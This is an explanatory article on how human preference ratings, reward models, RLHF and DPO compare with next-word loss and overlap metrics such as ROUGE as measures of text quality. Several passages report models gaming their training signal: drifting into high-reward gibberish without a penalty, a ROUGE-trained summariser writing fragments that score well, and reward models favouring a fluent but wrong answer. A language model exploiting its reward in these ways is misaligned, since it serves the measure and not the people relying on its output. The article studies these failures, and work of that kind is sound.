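# Human preference ratings as a proxy for text quality in training language models

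## What annotators rate, and how ratings train a model

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every word that could come next in a text. It writes by repeatedly using those probabilities to pick the next word. Assistants such as ChatGPT get most of their command of language from training on this kind of prediction, but much of their manner comes from a later stage of training, in which people read and judge the model's answers.

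A preference rating is a person's judgement of how good a model's answer is. It can be a score for one answer or a comparison, in which the person chooses the better of two. The people who give ratings, usually for pay, are called annotators. Developers have no direct way to measure whether a text is good, so they train models towards the kind of answer that annotators rate highly. This makes the rating a proxy, or measurable substitute, for quality. Researchers disagree about how good a proxy it is, partly because "good" can mean different things.

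### One battle, three texts

Hugging Face's *Illustrating Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)*, a 2022 introduction by Nathan Lambert and three co-authors, illustrates the difficulty with three kinds of writing. Stories call for creativity, informative text should be true, and code should run. A request for a text about the Battle of Hastings, where William of Normandy defeated King Harold of England in October 1066, shows how little these demands have in common.

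The writer of a short story about Harold's army in battle has to invent details, such as a boy who has stolen his brother's boots, and a reader who objects that no chronicle mentions the boots has misunderstood the genre. The same boy would spoil an encyclopedia entry, however lifelike he is, because its readers want to know what happened. A quiz program about the battle must print a question, read the reply, compare it with the stored answer and keep the score. One missing bracket can stop the program from starting, however charming its text is.

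A quality that improves one of these texts can be a fault in another. Surprise is a large part of a story's appeal, but an encyclopedia's readers will want a source for a surprising claim, and surprising behavior in a program is a bug. Hedging suits the encyclopedia better than the other two. The tradition that an arrow in the eye killed Harold rests on doubtful evidence, so a careful encyclopedist writes "perhaps". A novelist who writes "perhaps" at the moment of the king's death has probably ruined the scene, and the quiz program has to store one answer and mark the others wrong. Brevity improves the encyclopedia entry up to a point, but it can deprive a story of detail it needs, and in code it often produces a clever line that the next programmer cannot read.

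What counts as a good text also depends on the reader. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, points out that an engineer repairing live software and a student new to programming want different explanations of the same code, just as a doctor and a patient want different accounts of the same disease. An article on the Battle of Hastings that assumes readers know what a fyrd was (the Anglo-Saxon levy) suits a historian but confuses a ten-year-old, while one written for the ten-year-old would bore the historian. Neither reader is wrong about quality, and either might want three lines one day and thirty pages another.

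A formula for good text would have to account for the kind of text, the reader and the reader's purpose, and Lambert and his co-authors doubt that anyone can write one. Cross-entropy, the formula developers do have, measures only the probability the model assigned to the word that actually came next. Ratings avoid the problem because a reader can judge which of two stories is better without anyone having to define a good story.

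### From base model to assistant

The best-known way to train a model on those judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the steps, with numbers, for InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that came before ChatGPT. InstructGPT is long out of date but remains a clear worked example.

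The researchers began with GPT-3, a base model, which has learned only to predict the next word. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 further to predict those answers, on about 13,000 prompts. This is called supervised fine-tuning. The model still learns to predict the next word, but from answers written for it to imitate instead of from web text. Some developers skip this stage. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic used something closer to a standing prompt and relied on ratings for the rest.

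Writing good answers is slow and expensive. Lambert observes in his textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier, so the next step is to collect ratings. The contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, most of them written by OpenAI's customers and the rest by the contractors. Each prompt yields a lot of data, because ranking four answers produces six pairwise comparisons and ranking nine produces 36.

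Scores out of ten are unreliable because one annotator's six is another's eight, and these differences between annotators obscure the differences between texts. Asking annotators to compare texts instead reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a newer dataset from Nvidia, contains over 40,000 comparisons in which annotators also graded how much better the preferred text was. Annotators from one supplier, Scale AI, mostly made firm choices. Annotators from another, Translated, who handled the prompts in languages other than English, clustered near the middle of the same scale. Wang and colleagues suspect that the two firms train annotators differently, though easier prompts could also explain the difference.

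The ratings are then used to train a reward model. This is a second language model whose last layer, which produces next-word probabilities, has been replaced with one that produces a single number. The model takes a prompt and an answer, and the number it produces is the reward. Training raises the reward for answers that annotators chose and lowers it for answers they passed over. InstructGPT's reward model had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), against 175 billion for the largest model it trained.

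The reinforcement learning stage uses no annotators. The language model writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the language model in small steps to make high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues trained their model this way on about 256,000 answers to some 31,000 prompts.

Without a constraint, training can teach the model to produce text that earns a high reward but that no reader would want, in bad cases gibberish. Developers therefore penalise drift from the starting model. For each answer, they take the logarithm of the ratio between its current probability and its probability under the starting model, multiply it by a small constant, and subtract the result from the reward. InstructGPT used a constant of 0.02. If an answer has 200 tokens (words or pieces of words), each on average 28%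 more likely than before the training, the logarithm is about 0.25 per token, or 50 for the whole answer, and the penalty is one point of reward. The drift then increases the net reward only if the reward model scores the new style of answer more than one point higher.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), one of the methods reviewed in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026), trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, using a fixed copy of the starting model as the reference.

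Developers now also train models on feedback that doesn't come from human raters. Song describes a shift towards using language models as judges, and developers add verifiable rewards (automatic checks, such as running a program's tests) and rubrics (written lists of criteria) where a task allows. According to Lambert, it is unknown how much of the rating behind the latest models still comes from people.

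### The formula behind the reward

A reward model has to turn "A beat B" into a number for A and a number for B. The usual recipe is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), from October of this year, still presents as the standard design. Every answer has a reward r, and the chance that a person picks A over B depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

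P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

When two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50% predicted chance of being preferred. The higher-scoring answer's chance rises to 73% with a gap of 1, 88% with a gap of 2 and 95% with a gap of 3. Adding 100 to every reward changes no prediction, because predictions depend only on the gaps. A reward of 4 therefore doesn't show whether an answer is good, and the highest-scoring answer in a poor batch may still be poor. Lambert stresses that the chosen answer in a comparison can likewise be wrong, as long as the other answer was worse.

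Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. The loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigned to the answer the annotator chose. The loss is 0.13 if the reward model scored that answer 2 points above the other and 2.13 if 2 points below, and a larger loss produces a larger correction to the model. Over many thousands of comparisons, the reward model learns to rank pairs as the annotators did, and to give widely different scores only where their choices were consistent.

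Bai and colleagues tested the formula by sorting held-out comparisons by the size of the reward gap and checking how often annotators had chosen the higher-scoring answer. For reward models trained only on ratings of helpfulness, the frequencies matched the formula closely. Models also trained on ratings of harmfulness were slightly underconfident. They report that the match holds for answers like those in the training data, but that they saw serious failures when reinforcement learning pushed rewards much higher.

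The formula makes strong assumptions about people, including that their choices reflect a single hidden scale. Suppose readers prefer Hastings entry A to entry B for its detail, B to C for its style, and C to A because C is short. No three reward values can reproduce this cycle. If the preferences are equally strong, the best fit gives all three entries the same reward and predicts a 50% chance of either entry being chosen in each comparison. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists such cycles among the known violations of the model and says they occur because different attributes decide different comparisons.

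Another assumption is that all annotators share the same scale. Gârbacea imagines a pool in which 60% of annotators like direct answers and 40% like caveats. The Bradley–Terry model turns this split into a reward gap of about 0.4 in favour of directness. It would produce the same gap if every annotator wavered and picked the direct answer 60% of the time. The 60–40 split therefore doesn't show whether annotators disagree with one another or are each undecided, although the two cases call for quite different assistants.

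Finally, the method treats rewards as independent of context. But the reward model takes the prompt as input along with the answer, so it can use context that the user states, such as "I am ten." Gârbacea therefore overstates the case in writing that training on pooled preferences treats all requests as equivalent. Context missing from the prompt, such as how much time the user has, does not affect the reward. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that an answer also gets the same reward whatever other answers it was compared with.

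### At the annotator's screen

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against treating preference data as ground truth, because annotators follow instructions, work under time pressure and often judge ambiguous material. These conditions affect the ratings and vary a lot from project to project.

In a 2022 Anthropic study, Bai and colleagues asked workers from the hiring platforms Mechanical Turk and Upwork to write a request, choose the more helpful and honest of two replies, and continue the conversation from there. The researchers let workers decide what "helpful" meant, hoping that variety and the wisdom of the crowd would make up for the loose definition. They did not expect workers to do much fact-checking. When the team looked for its most prolific workers, it found that about 20 people had produced some 80% of the data. Workers could show how strongly they preferred a reply, but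 the researchers dropped the weakest preferences and gave the rest equal weight.

OpenAI's contractors mostly judged answers to requests that other people had typed. They read the answers one at a time, gave each a score from 1 to 7, and answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether it gave harmful advice. Then they ranked the answers, with ties allowed. They had to infer what the writer of the request wanted, and skip the request if the task was very unclear. While producing training data, they put helpfulness to the user above truth and harmlessness, but for the final evaluations Ouyang and colleagues told them to put truth and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". The reward model was therefore trained on ratings that followed different priorities from those used to evaluate the finished system. Better judgement by the annotators could not have removed this mismatch,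 because it came from the instructions.

More recent work controls the process more tightly. For HelpSteer3-Preference, three to five annotators judged each pair of answers. They chose from six grades, ranging from one answer being "much better" to the other being "much better", or rejected both, and gave their reasons in a sentence or two. Annotators for code needed experience as software engineers and had to consider comments and coding style in addition to the general guidelines. All annotators could search the web but could not consult a language model. Wang and colleagues kept the three closest judgements for each pair and discarded pairs on which even those were far apart, reasoning that the task was too subjective or that someone had missed something important. This filtering cleans the data but also removes some of the cases on which competent readers disagree.

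How much time raters get is harder to learn from published guidelines. Casilli (2025), in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, reproduces a September 2025 Guardian report in which a rater who worked on Google's Gemini through a contractor said her time per task was cut from 30 minutes to 15. In that time she had to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words per response, sometimes more. This is one rater's account, but the newspaper heard about tightening deadlines from ten trainers. Futurism's *AI Grunt Work* includes Google's response that raters' feedback helps measure its products but does not directly affect its models. If that is right, the rush distorts Google's measurements of Gemini's quality but does not affect its training.

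### Quality, rating, prediction and interest

People use "human preferences" loosely to mean at least four different things. Quality is how well a text does what a text of its kind should do. The annotator's rating is one person's judgement of that quality, made under a given set of instructions and in the time available. The reward model's prediction is a numerical estimate of what such a person would choose. The user's interest is what serves the person who asked.

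Ratings can differ from quality for simple reasons. Bai and colleagues found that their workers often preferred answers containing broken links, although they could have checked each link with one click. The instructions given to raters can also distort ratings. OpenAI told its contractors to reward epistemic humility, meaning candour about the limits of one's knowledge, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this partly explains why InstructGPT hedged so much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately and mentioned the cannonball's density, although the pumpkin would most likely explode.

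The reward model adds errors of its own. InstructGPT's reward models predicted the preferred answer in 72% of comparisons by the annotators whose ratings had trained them, and in 70% of comparisons by other annotators. Some of the errors reflect disagreement among annotators, which no reward model can eliminate. Others may come from shortcuts the model learns. If most winning answers in the data are detailed or polite, the model may score detail and politeness highly even where they are irrelevant (*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, 2026).

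Bai and colleagues describe a reward-model failure on a pair of answers about how American presidential elections work, which researchers had written as a test. One answer admits ignorance and suggests a Google search. The other is fluent and purportedly based on a government website, but it gives the total number of electors as 270, which is the number a candidate needs to win, out of 538. The reward models scored the fluent answer far higher. That answer is mostly correct, so one could argue that it is the better of the two. Even if it is worse, the example does not show why the reward models preferred it. They may have mispredicted what annotators would choose, which calls for better prediction, or correctly predicted that annotators would also be misled, which calls for better-informed ratings.

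The user's interest is the hardest to observe. An annotator who judges somebody else's request sees only its words, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the annotator could misunderstand what the user meant. They also mention that customers who build products on the model might want people to spend as long as possible on their platform, which is not necessarily what those people want. Collecting ratings directly from users, as many applications now do with thumbs-up buttons, removes the guesswork about what they meant, but users can still approve of responses that don't serve their interests. A pupil who asks for a finished essay on the Battle of Hastings and gets a good one will press thumbs-up, but whether it served her depends on whether she was supposed to be learning to write it.

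## Why predicting the next word misses what readers want

Next-word training minimises cross-entropy, and a low cross-entropy is compatible with a good deal of writing that nobody wants to read.

### The cost of a wrong word

For a text of N words, y1 to yN, that follows a prompt x, the loss is

L = −[log p(y1 | x) + log p(y2 | x, y1) + … + log p(yN | x, y1, …, yN−1)]

Each term is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next word, given everything before it. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A word the model gave a probability of 100% adds 0 nats to the total, a word given 50% adds 0.69, and a word given 1% adds 4.61. Dividing the total by N gives the average loss. Researchers often report perplexity instead, which is e raised to the power of the average loss.

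Take a 20-word answer to the question of where William became king, and treat each word as one token:

> After his decisive victory at Hastings in October 1066, William of Normandy received the crown in London on Christmas Day.

Only "London" answers the question. Suppose a model gives substantial probability to both London and Winchester, the old royal seat of Wessex, and assigns typical probabilities to adjectives. The probabilities here are invented, but the losses follow from them.

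| Word | Probability | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| London | 50% | 0.69 |
| Winchester | 30% | 1.20 |
| decisive | 20% | 1.61 |
| celebrated | 1% | 4.61 |

Replacing London with Winchester makes the answer wrong and adds 0.51 nats to the loss, if the other words keep their probabilities. Replacing "decisive" with "celebrated" does no harm but adds 3 nats. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) found that short stories by two base models averaged 1.9 and 2.1 nats per token when another base model scored them. At that rate, the loss for the whole answer is about 40 nats, so the wrong city raises it by about 1% and the adjective by more than 7%.

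A model trained well on history might give London a 95% probability as the site of the coronation and Winchester 1%, in which case the wrong city would add about 4.6 nats to the loss. A factual error can therefore raise the loss sharply, but only if the model already gave it a low probability. An error adds less to the loss where the model is uncertain, which is also where it is most likely to make one. Training also treats the text on the page as correct, so if a web page puts the coronation in Winchester, training on that page makes "Winchester" more probable.

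### Where the mismatch comes from

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) lists several causes of the gap between predicting human text and writing good text. One is that the loss does not distinguish important errors, such as invented facts, from unimportant ones, such as the choice between two synonyms. In the Hastings quiz example, the missing bracket that stops the program from starting is one token among hundreds, and the loss scores it with the same formula as a word in a comment.

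Another cause is that the model learns to imitate everyone who wrote the training text, good and bad. Average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. If 70 pages in 100 give London and 30 give Winchester, a model that predicts 70% and 30% has an average loss of 0.61 nats on that word. A model that gives London 99% has an average loss of 1.39, although it is nearer the truth. The model learns to match the frequencies of styles and purposes in the same way. Ouyang and colleagues call the objective "misaligned" because predicting the next token of a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions. On the web, an exam question about William often precedes another exam question, so a second question can be an excellent prediction even when it is useless as a reply. *RLSR* (2025), a paper on training models to follow instructions, reports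 that base models often extend the input in this way or repeat themselves.

The loss also penalizes a model much more for giving too little probability to a word that then appears than for giving a little to words that don't belong. A word with a one-in-a-million chance adds 13.8 nats to the loss when it appears, while reserving 2% of the probability for words that no sensible writer would use next adds only 0.02 nats per word. Training therefore leaves a little probability on a very large number of words. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) call this the "unreliable tail" and say it consists of tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together come up too often. If 2% of draws came from the tail, a 200-word passage would contain four such words on average, and fewer than one passage in 50 would contain none.

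A bad draw can also lead to further errors. In training, the model predicts each word from words that a person wrote, but in use it continues from its own words, including its mistakes. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, describe this difference, known as exposure bias, as a reason errors accumulate. Once the model has written "Winchester", a description of the coronation in Winchester's cathedral is a natural continuation, and every later word may be probable given the ones before. Paulus and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by showing the model its own previous word instead of the human one a quarter of the time during training.

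### Probable text and good text

*A Probability–Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (2024) gives the usual reasoning for using a model's probabilities to measure quality: a text that is probable under a model of human writing should resemble human writing, so people should judge it good. Holtzman and colleagues tested this reasoning by having GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, continue the opening lines of web documents. They compared several methods of picking words, generating 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with each.

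Picking the most probable word every time produced text with a perplexity of 1.50, against 12.38 for the human originals. Lower perplexity means the text is more probable under the model. Yet 74% of the generated passages ended in a loop, with the same phrase at least three times in a row, compared with 0.3% of the human ones. Beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations open and looks for the most probable one overall, reached a perplexity of 1.48 and looped in 29% of passages. Given an opening about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, it began to describe a study and then kept repeating the name of a Mexican university. Loops continue because each repetition of a phrase makes the next more probable.

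Drawing words at random in proportion to their probabilities avoided loops but let through very unlikely words. Perplexity rose to 22.73, and the text drifted into nonsense, such as the word "umidauda". Holtzman and colleagues proposed nucleus sampling, which draws only from the smallest set of words whose probabilities add up to, say, 95%. It brought perplexity to 13.13 and loops to 0.4%, both close to human text, without any training on human ratings. Some apparent failures of next-word training therefore come from how people pick words from the trained model.

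Better ways of selecting words from a model's predictions do not make probability a good measure of text quality. Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that people avoid saying what the reader can already guess, so good writing cannot be the most predictable writing. If they are right, training a larger model on the same objective will not make its most probable text its best.

In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) asked 146 crowdworkers to rate 100 GPT-2 continuations, spread across the range of probabilities, on a five-point scale. Ratings rose with log probability up to about −58 and then fell, a pattern they call the likelihood trap. For one prompt, a complaint about a company's phone menu, a continuation with a log probability of −229 was a jumble of letters and names, one at −86 was a reasonable sentence about the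 company's excuses, and one at −23 repeated the complaint.

Fewer than 0.5% of random samples were probable enough to fall in the trap, so it matters mainly to someone searching for the most probable text. Zhang and colleagues therefore tried cutting off the top of the range and favouring high-probability sentences below it. This method also performed poorly compared with word-by-word sampling. *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (2022) proposes that the curve has this shape because good text tends to carry about as much surprise as the model's own samples do on average.

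Recent tests have found the same gap in newer systems. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) reports ratings in which text generated by beam search averaged 2.00 out of 5 and human text 3.26. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) examined transcripts from speech models that had started to babble. Three language models scored 2,750 stretches of speech, and no perplexity threshold separated the gibberish from the readable speech, partly because repetitive loops are easy to predict. *Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported* (2026) compared two models that build up a text over several passes instead of writing it from left to right. In one of eight comparisons, a 4.6-fold advantage in perplexity brought no advantage in judged quality. The judges were language models, so the result is weaker evidence about human readers.

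Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) prove in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* that if a model of the common Transformer design predicts some sequence accurately and confidently, another sequence must exist that it gets wrong at very low perplexity. The proof doesn't show how often a user would encounter such a sequence.

### When the loss gets worse and the ratings improve

Ouyang and colleagues also found a gap between predicting text well and producing answers people prefer during InstructGPT's supervised fine-tuning on example answers. After one epoch, or complete pass through the examples, the model was already overfitting, and its validation loss, the loss on examples held out of training, was getting worse. That is normally a reason to stop, but they trained for 16 epochs because more epochs improved both the reward model's scores and the human ratings.

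The paper doesn't explain the result, but one possible explanation is that validation loss measures the probability of one contractor's exact wording. A model trained on its examples many times can assign very high probability to its own phrasing, so its loss is large wherever the held-out answer uses different words. An annotator reading the model's answer doesn't see the held-out answer and has no reason to rate the model's lower for the difference.

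Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found something similar using correct answers instead of ratings. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on worked solutions and tested it on competition mathematics and graduate-level science. With the same number of training updates, it averaged 39% after 32 epochs on 1,600 solutions and 17% after one epoch on 51,200. Accuracy kept rising with repetition while validation loss got worse. A solution can consist entirely of probable words without ever reaching an answer, and much of the difference lay in whether the model finished. The 32-epoch models finished 89% of their attempts, and the one-epoch models only 24%.

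Validation loss does sometimes track the quality of a model's output. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) fine-tuned models for four business tasks. Beyond about two epochs, validation loss worsened, judged quality did not improve, and general instruction-following declined. With the model, data and training recipe held fixed, runs with lower validation loss tended to produce better output. The rank correlations between loss and quality ranged from −0.38 to −0.88, where −1 would mean that lower loss always went with better output. The relationship did not carry over from one model family to another.

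O'Neill and colleagues work at Baseten, a company with customers for this kind of fine-tuning. Loss was unusually likely to track quality in their data, because they had revised every training answer until it passed the same evaluation they later used to judge the models. A model that imitated those answers closely was close to doing the job well. InstructGPT's examples covered all sorts of requests, which have many good answers, but the data contains only one for each.

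### Counting shared words

Researchers looked for better measures long before they had reward models. Hugging Face's introduction describes BLEU and ROUGE as attempts to compensate for the shortcomings of the loss. Both count the words or short runs of words that a model's output shares with a reference text written by a person. BLEU comes from translation, and ROUGE is the usual choice for summaries. ROUGE-1 counts single words, ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L measures the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order.

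Suppose the reference summary of an article is "William defeated Harold at Hastings in 1066 and became king of England." A model writes "In 1066 Normandy's duke beat the English king and took his throne." This is a good summary, but only four of its 12 words appear in the reference, so its ROUGE-1 score is 33%, and its ROUGE-2 score is 9%. Swapping the names in the reference gives "Harold defeated William at Hastings in 1066 and became king of England," which is false but scores 100% on ROUGE-1 and 73% on ROUGE-2.

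Such failures partly cancel out over thousands of documents. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019) notes that ROUGE agrees well with human judgement about which of two systems is better overall. But the study's 2,500 human ratings showed that ROUGE scores barely distinguished good summaries of the same document from bad ones. Training depends on this second kind of comparison, because it has to make the better answer to a given prompt more likely. Stiennon and colleagues found that ROUGE agreed with their annotators about 57% of the time on summaries from models trained by imitation, but only about 50% of the time, which is chance level, on summaries from a model trained with human feedback.

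Paulus and colleagues had already tested ROUGE as a training target. They trained a summariser of news articles in three ways: with next-word prediction, with reinforcement learning that used ROUGE-L as the reward, and with a mixture of the two. Human evaluators then scored summaries of 100 articles on a scale of 1 to 10, with five evaluators for each summary.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | Readability | Relevance |
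|---|---|---|---|
| Next-word prediction | 38.30 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 41.16 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model trained on ROUGE alone had the highest ROUGE score and the worst summaries. Its summary of an article about a Formula 1 race included fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." That summary scored 50 on ROUGE-1, while the next-word model's more readable summary of the same article scored 42. *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (2019) suggests that training on ROUGE erased what the model had learned about language from predicting the next word. The human evaluations support that reading, since the model trained on both ROUGE and next-word prediction was rated above the other two.

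More recent work has found some use for word overlap. *BLEUBERI* (2025) used BLEU as the reward for training modern base models to follow instructions. On creative tasks, where rewarding overlap with a single reference should do the most harm, a model trained this way scored 66.7, compared with 67.2 for one trained with a reward model and 60.4 for one trained by imitation. Random rewards brought no meaningful gains in general instruction-following, so the overlap itself was providing useful information. Even a rule as crude as BLEU can evidently improve a capable model if the references are good. But someone still has to supply those references, and BLEU cannot score an answer higher for improving on them.

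### What a low loss is good for

Cross-entropy is still a useful way to train a language model. To predict "London" reliably, a model has to pick up some history, and to predict a closing bracket it has to keep track of the opening one. Lower loss at this stage generally goes with greater ability across many tasks, which is why developers have spent so much money on lowering it. Even Holtzman and colleagues, who give examples of bad text, begin by observing that likelihood training produces good models for a broad range of language tasks.

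The apparent conflict comes from using one formula, cross-entropy, for two purposes. Its average over human text is a fairly good measure of how well a model predicts what people write. People often also treat the probability a model assigns to a particular answer as a measure of how good the answer is. It is a poor measure of that, and it may not improve as the model gets better at prediction. Stiennon and colleagues found that making their imitation-trained models larger did not reliably bring the models' probabilities closer to annotators' choices between summaries.

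An exercise in Lambert's textbook shows how much ability a model has before any training on human preferences. The reader takes a base model with 1 billion parameters, which at first rambles and repeats the prompt, and trains it on example conversations. After a few hundred steps, it gives concise answers and stops. The loss is still cross-entropy, applied only to the answers. A few hundred steps cannot have taught the model English, so the exercise mostly changes which of its existing behaviors it uses.

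Next-word training also preserves abilities that annotators' ratings may not cover. Ouyang and colleagues found that their model got worse at some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation during reinforcement learning. They recovered much of the loss by mixing in next-word prediction on the original kind of training text, and annotators liked the results just as well.

### What ratings could repair

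Ratings most directly address the equal weighting of tokens. An annotator can reject an answer for one wrong city but forgive many odd adjectives. Stiennon and colleagues tested whether a reward model can learn this distinction by reversing the roles of the people in human-written summaries, much like swapping William and Harold. Their larger reward model scored the original higher 97% of the time, although the two versions share nearly all their words. The annotators whose judgements trained it could see the source post. Someone who rates an answer about the coronation without a source has to know where it took place or look it up.

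Ratings can also separate good authors from bad ones within the mixture because comparisons, unlike frequencies, show which of two answers is better. Carefully chosen examples partly achieve this too, as Lambert's exercise shows, but they only give the model something to imitate, while a comparison also gives it something to avoid.

Reinforcement learning scores only what the model produces, so the model is under less pressure to cover everything people write. A nonsense word sampled from the tail of the model's distribution lowers the reward, while leaving out a phrase that some people use has no penalty except the one for drifting from the starting model. This can reduce variety. Training on the model's own answers also removes much of the mismatch between learning from human-written context and generating from its own. Reinforcement learning brings that benefit whatever the source of the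 reward. Paulus and colleagues' ROUGE-trained model had it too, but wrote the worst summaries of the three models compared.

However, ratings provide less detailed feedback than cross-entropy, which supplies a correction at every word, regardless of which words matter. If the Hastings answer names Winchester and gets a low reward, that single number applies equally to the wrong city and to the 19 words that were fine. It takes many more rated answers, some with the right city and some without, to identify the city as the problem.

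## The case for ratings: readers are the best available judges

The case for ratings is that people write for readers, so a text that its readers find clear, useful or moving has mostly succeeded. On this view, readers' judgement is probably the closest developers will get to a definition of quality, and they should trust a formula only as far as it matches that judgement. Stiennon and colleagues built this idea into their standard for summaries of Reddit posts, which defines a good summary as one that faithfully conveys the post to a reader who sees only the summary.

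Defenders of ratings also argue that people can recognise good writing even when they couldn't define it or produce it themselves. Bai and colleagues expect human feedback to have its largest advantage where people have "complex intuitions that are easy to elicit but difficult to formalize and automate".

The rest of the case for ratings comes from experiments. Between 2019 and 2022, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic repeatedly compared models trained on ratings with models trained on something else, and readers mostly preferred the ones trained on ratings. Those models are long obsolete, but the experiments are still the main evidence for the method.

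### Happy constables and copied sentences

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used human preferences to train a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters to continue passages from books. Annotators read a passage and four short continuations, then picked the most "positive and happy" one or, for a separate model, the most vividly descriptive. In one passage, three characters walk up to the counter of a police station, where a senior constable is studying some papers. In a continuation from the model trained for happiness, the constable stands up and smiles, obviously pleased to see them.

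About 5,000 human choices were enough to train the models, and 20,000 brought no clear improvement. On 1,024 test passages, with three annotators voting on each, the trained models beat the original model 88% of the time for happiness and 86% for description. The researchers also trained a model for happiness using a classifier that had learned to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones. Annotators preferred the model trained on human choices in 77% of cases, which suggests that a classifier trained on product reviews is a poor judge of happiness in novels.

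Training on human preferences worked less well for summaries. Ziegler and colleagues used 60,000 human choices between summaries of news articles and Reddit posts to train GPT-2. Annotators preferred the resulting model's summaries to human-written ones 84% of the time for news and 96% for Reddit, which is suspiciously high for GPT-2. The researchers found that the model mostly copied whole sentences from the source and had little skill beyond choosing which ones. Annotators slightly preferred the even cruder method of copying the first three sentences of the text, which beat the trained model 60–40 on news and 55–45 on Reddit.

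Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations for why annotators preferred copied sentences. The first is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate, and the researchers had told annotators to penalise inaccuracy but never mentioned copying. When they checked 30 summaries from each source, they judged 29 of the model's news summaries and 26 of its Reddit summaries accurate, against 19 and 8 for a model trained to imitate human summaries. Readers who chose the copied sentences were therefore getting something of value. The second explanation is that checking whether a sentence appears in the source is quick, so an annotator in a hurry can use copying as a test of accuracy without judging whether the summary is good. The researchers concluded that the annotators had not been evaluating the quality they wanted the model to learn. They also called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the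 same workforce that trained it, since a high score might show only that the model had learned those people's habits.

### A second attempt at summaries

A year later Stiennon and colleagues, an overlapping team, treated the failure as a management problem. They gave annotators paid practice with feedback, answered their questions in a shared chat room, and dismissed the lowest performers. They also replaced the few lines of instructions used for Reddit in 2019 with a list of what to look for in rough order of importance, from whether the summary captured the essence of the post to whether it matched the post's style. Before comparing two summaries, annotators wrote down what they took each to mean without having seen the post, which exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading it.

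The researchers collected about 65,000 comparisons, then measured how often annotators preferred a model's summary to the one the Reddit poster had written. A model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on the ratings, won 61% of the time. A model ten times its size, trained only to imitate the posters' summaries, won 43% of the time.

The models trained on ratings had learned to write longer summaries, which cover more. The researchers estimated that length explained about a third of the advantage that a larger, 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on ratings had over an imitation-trained model of the same size. After the researchers corrected for length, annotators still preferred the larger rating-trained model's summaries to the posters' about 65% of the time. In separate scoring, its summaries received full marks for overall quality on 45% of posts, compared with 20% for the imitation-trained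 model's and 23% for the posters'.

ROUGE was a worse guide to quality than the reward model, which was trained on readers' judgements. On pairs of summaries from the model trained on ratings, the reward model agreed with annotators 62% of the time, while ROUGE did about as well as chance. Choosing the summary with the best ROUGE score from a large batch also improved quality much less than choosing the one with the highest reward. This result is weaker evidence against ROUGE than it may seem, because the reward model, unlike ROUGE, had learned from the same kind of judgements used to compare them.

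Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge a gap in their experiment. Their annotators spent thousands of hours comparing summaries, while the imitation-trained model learned from whatever Reddit users had written. Imitation might have done much better if the same annotators had spent those hours writing excellent summaries, but the researchers couldn't afford to test this. The result therefore shows that ratings beat imitation of ordinary text, but not that a given sum of money is better spent on ratings than on good examples.

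Like the annotators of 2019, the new annotators preferred the first three sentences of news articles to the reference summaries, which came from the highlights on news sites. This time the researchers examined 20 cases of strong preference and found that the annotators had good reasons. Thirteen of the reference summaries left out a key point, often because the writer assumed that readers had seen the headline, and ten contained information that wasn't in the article. The 2019 annotators may therefore have been right to reject the human summaries, at least on news.

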